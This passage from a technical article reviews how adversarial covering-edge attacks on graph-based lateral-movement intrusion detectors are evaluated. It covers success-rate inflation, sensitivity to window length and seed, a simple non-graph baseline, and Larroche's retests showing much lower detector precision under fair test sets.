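| Hidden by 5 edges | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Hidden by 10 edges | 48 | 15 | 30 |
| Success rate with 10 edges, caught targets only | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Success rate with 10 edges, all targets | 68% | 65% | 80% |
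| Targets still caught with 10 edges | 32 | 35 | 20 |

Counting targets that the detector had already missed inflates an attack's success rate. In the middle column, the attack hid 15 of the 50 connections that the detector had caught, a success rate of 30%. Including the 50 that the detector had missed raises the rate to 65%, but calculated this way, the rate would already be 50% before the attack added any edges.

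Published success rates can include targets that the detector missed before the attack. On the Los Alamos data, Wang and colleagues reported a 12% success rate against VGRNN with no added edges and 68% with two. If the attack exposed no target that VGRNN had missed, two edges hid 56 of every 88 detected targets, or 64%. The gap between 68% and 64% is small because VGRNN had missed few targets, but it would be larger for a detector that missed more before the attack.

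The attack's success rate on caught targets can also mislead. In the invented example, the defence lowers this rate from 60% to 30%, but the defended detector still catches only three more connections than the plain one because it missed so many before the attack. It may have caught only the most obvious connections, which are the hardest to hide. Under the adaptive attack, it catches 12 fewer than the plain detector.

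### Results that depend on the window and the seed

Zhao and Hassan tried four window lengths for each of 16 combinations of detector and dataset. In 11 combinations, the worst window's average precision was more than 20% below the best window's. On OpTC, Argus's average precision fell from 0.760 with six-minute windows to 0.033 with 150-minute windows. No single length worked for every detector. On OpTC, six minutes was best for Argus and Euler, and 150 minutes for VGRNN and Pikachu.

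A longer window also includes more genuine links around each machine, which could change how many covering edges an attacker needs. The result of testing a defence may therefore depend on the window used.

Setting thresholds on randomly sampled validation data causes a similar problem. Across ten seeds, the share of attack campaigns that Argus detected on the Los Alamos data varied by 42.1 percentage points, or 24 campaigns. If researchers run a defended and an undefended detector once each, a 20-point gap between them could be due to chance. They can avoid this by choosing the validation data in advance instead of sampling it, or by reporting the spread over many seeds.

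A threshold fixed on the validation period can still fit the test period poorly. In the Los Alamos data, 12.5% of connections in the validation period were malicious, compared with 0.6% in the test period. However, anyone repeating the test would get the same threshold and the same error.

### A detector without graph layers

Zhao and Hassan built GIDS-Lite to check whether graph layers were worth including. GIDS-Lite describes each connection with 296 numbers, including how often the two machines have connected before and how many neighbours they share. It compresses these to 12 numbers by principal component analysis, a standard linear method, then reconstructs the original 296 from the 12. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error. Zhao and Hassan used the same settings for all four datasets.

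GIDS-Lite had the highest average precision on two of the datasets, with 0.980 on CI-2017 and 0.993 on OpTC. Pikachu was well ahead on the campus traffic, with 0.915 against 0.322, and VGRNN led on the Los Alamos data, with 0.620 against 0.510. GIDS-Lite ran up to 575 times faster than the slowest detector. Anyone proposing a defence for a graph neural network should include a baseline like this, because protecting the graph layers is only worthwhile if they improve detection.

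The two first places are less certain than they look because the scores being compared come from different test sets. GIDS-Lite's OpTC test set contained 9,389 malicious connections and 230 normal ones. With that mix, random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.98, and the worst possible ranking would give about 0.91, so Euler's score of 0.133 must come from a different mix. The scores of Argus and Euler on CI-2017 are also too low to come from the test set listed for GIDS-Lite.

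GIDS-Lite was also impractical despite its high average precision. On OpTC, it flagged 59% of normal connections. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 34% of malicious connections on the Los Alamos data and less than 4% on each of the other datasets.

### Fair tests for lateral-movement detectors

Different test sets are a common problem in research on lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised computer to reach another. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, compared how earlier studies had prepared the Los Alamos and OpTC data. Euler and Argus used only logins made with NTLM, the login protocol that the simulated intruders used. Pikachu's test left out many users whose accounts the intruders had not compromised. Both choices remove potential false alarms, and a real security team couldn't leave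 out those users because it wouldn't know which accounts were safe.

Merging events also changes the task. Suppose one computer harmlessly logs in to another once a minute for an hour, while an intruder logs in once elsewhere. One-minute windows produce 60 normal edges and one malicious edge, so random guessing has a precision of 1.6%. A one-hour window produces one of each, which raises that precision to 50%. Some of the apparent effect of window length may therefore come from the changed test set. Larroche recommends scoring every detector on the same individual events, however it groups them internally.

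OpTC is also difficult to test on because the published data doesn't mark which connections were malicious. Earlier studies usually labelled everything sent by a compromised computer as malicious, which gives about 25,000 connections. Larroche checked the logs by hand and found 1,359 malicious connections, of which 249 were related to lateral movement. With the broader labels, an attack could appear to hide thousands of malicious connections that were actually harmless.

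Larroche then retested three detectors with all relevant events included. The table shows their average precision as a percentage. The Pikachu paper did not report average precision.

| Detector | Los Alamos, original | Los Alamos, retest | OpTC, original | OpTC, retest | OpTC, lateral movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | – | 0.00 | – | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Euler | 5.23 | 0.02 | 8.8 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
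| Argus | 32.27 | 0.09 | 80.74 | 3.36 | 0.01 |

Argus's 0.09% on the Los Alamos data is still several hundred times better than guessing, because only 702 of about 370 million events were malicious. But analysts would have to search through an enormous number of false alarms. The ranking changed too on OpTC, where Argus had the highest AUC in the original papers but the lowest in the retest. For lateral movement alone, the three AUCs were between 0.43 and 0.53, about what guessing would give.

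These results matter for the covering-edge attacks, which two studies tested on the same detectors and datasets. When a detector flags a malicious connection along with thousands of harmless ones, hiding that connection hurts the defender less than the attack's success rate suggests.

A robustness test should report the attacker's success rate both per connection and per intrusion. Larroche notes that an analyst may need only a few alerts to uncover a whole intrusion. If an intruder makes five malicious connections and each has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, all five go unnoticed only 59% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent.

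### When the attack cannot be run

The covering-edge attack can't run on Pikachu, Anomal-E or GIDS-Lite because they don't provide the gradient it needs. This is a limit of the attack's search method, so covering edges that hide a malicious connection may still exist. In GIDS-Lite, for example, new connections change the counts of shared neighbours, which feed into the score.

An attacker can also search without a gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a method that needs only the model's outputs. It tries every possible single-edge change around the target, keeps the best one and repeats. With 1,000 possible edges and a budget of ten, it would score the graph about 10,000 times. That could be very slow on Pikachu, whose scoring took 537 times as long as Euler's when Wang and colleagues ran both on 9,000 computers. But slow scoring is weak protection, because an attacker could test a smaller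 set of promising edges.

Zhao and Hassan found an attack that works on GIDS-Lite. For each flagged connection, they calculated the smallest change to the 296 numbers that represent it that would bring its score below the threshold. Changes totalling up to two standard deviations cut recall by 78 percentage points on CI-2017 and 60 on OpTC, but by only one on the campus traffic.

This attack may be unrealistic because it can alter the numbers that identify each machine. When Zhao and Hassan let the attacker change only the connection history between the two machines, the typical change needed on CI-2017 rose from 1.8 to 7.7 standard deviations. On the campus traffic, 98% of the flagged connections became impossible to hide. Neither version searched for real connections that would produce the required numbers, so it is still unknown how well GIDS-Lite resists covering edges. A results table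 should mark such a case "not tested", because a success rate of 0% would suggest that the attack had run and failed.
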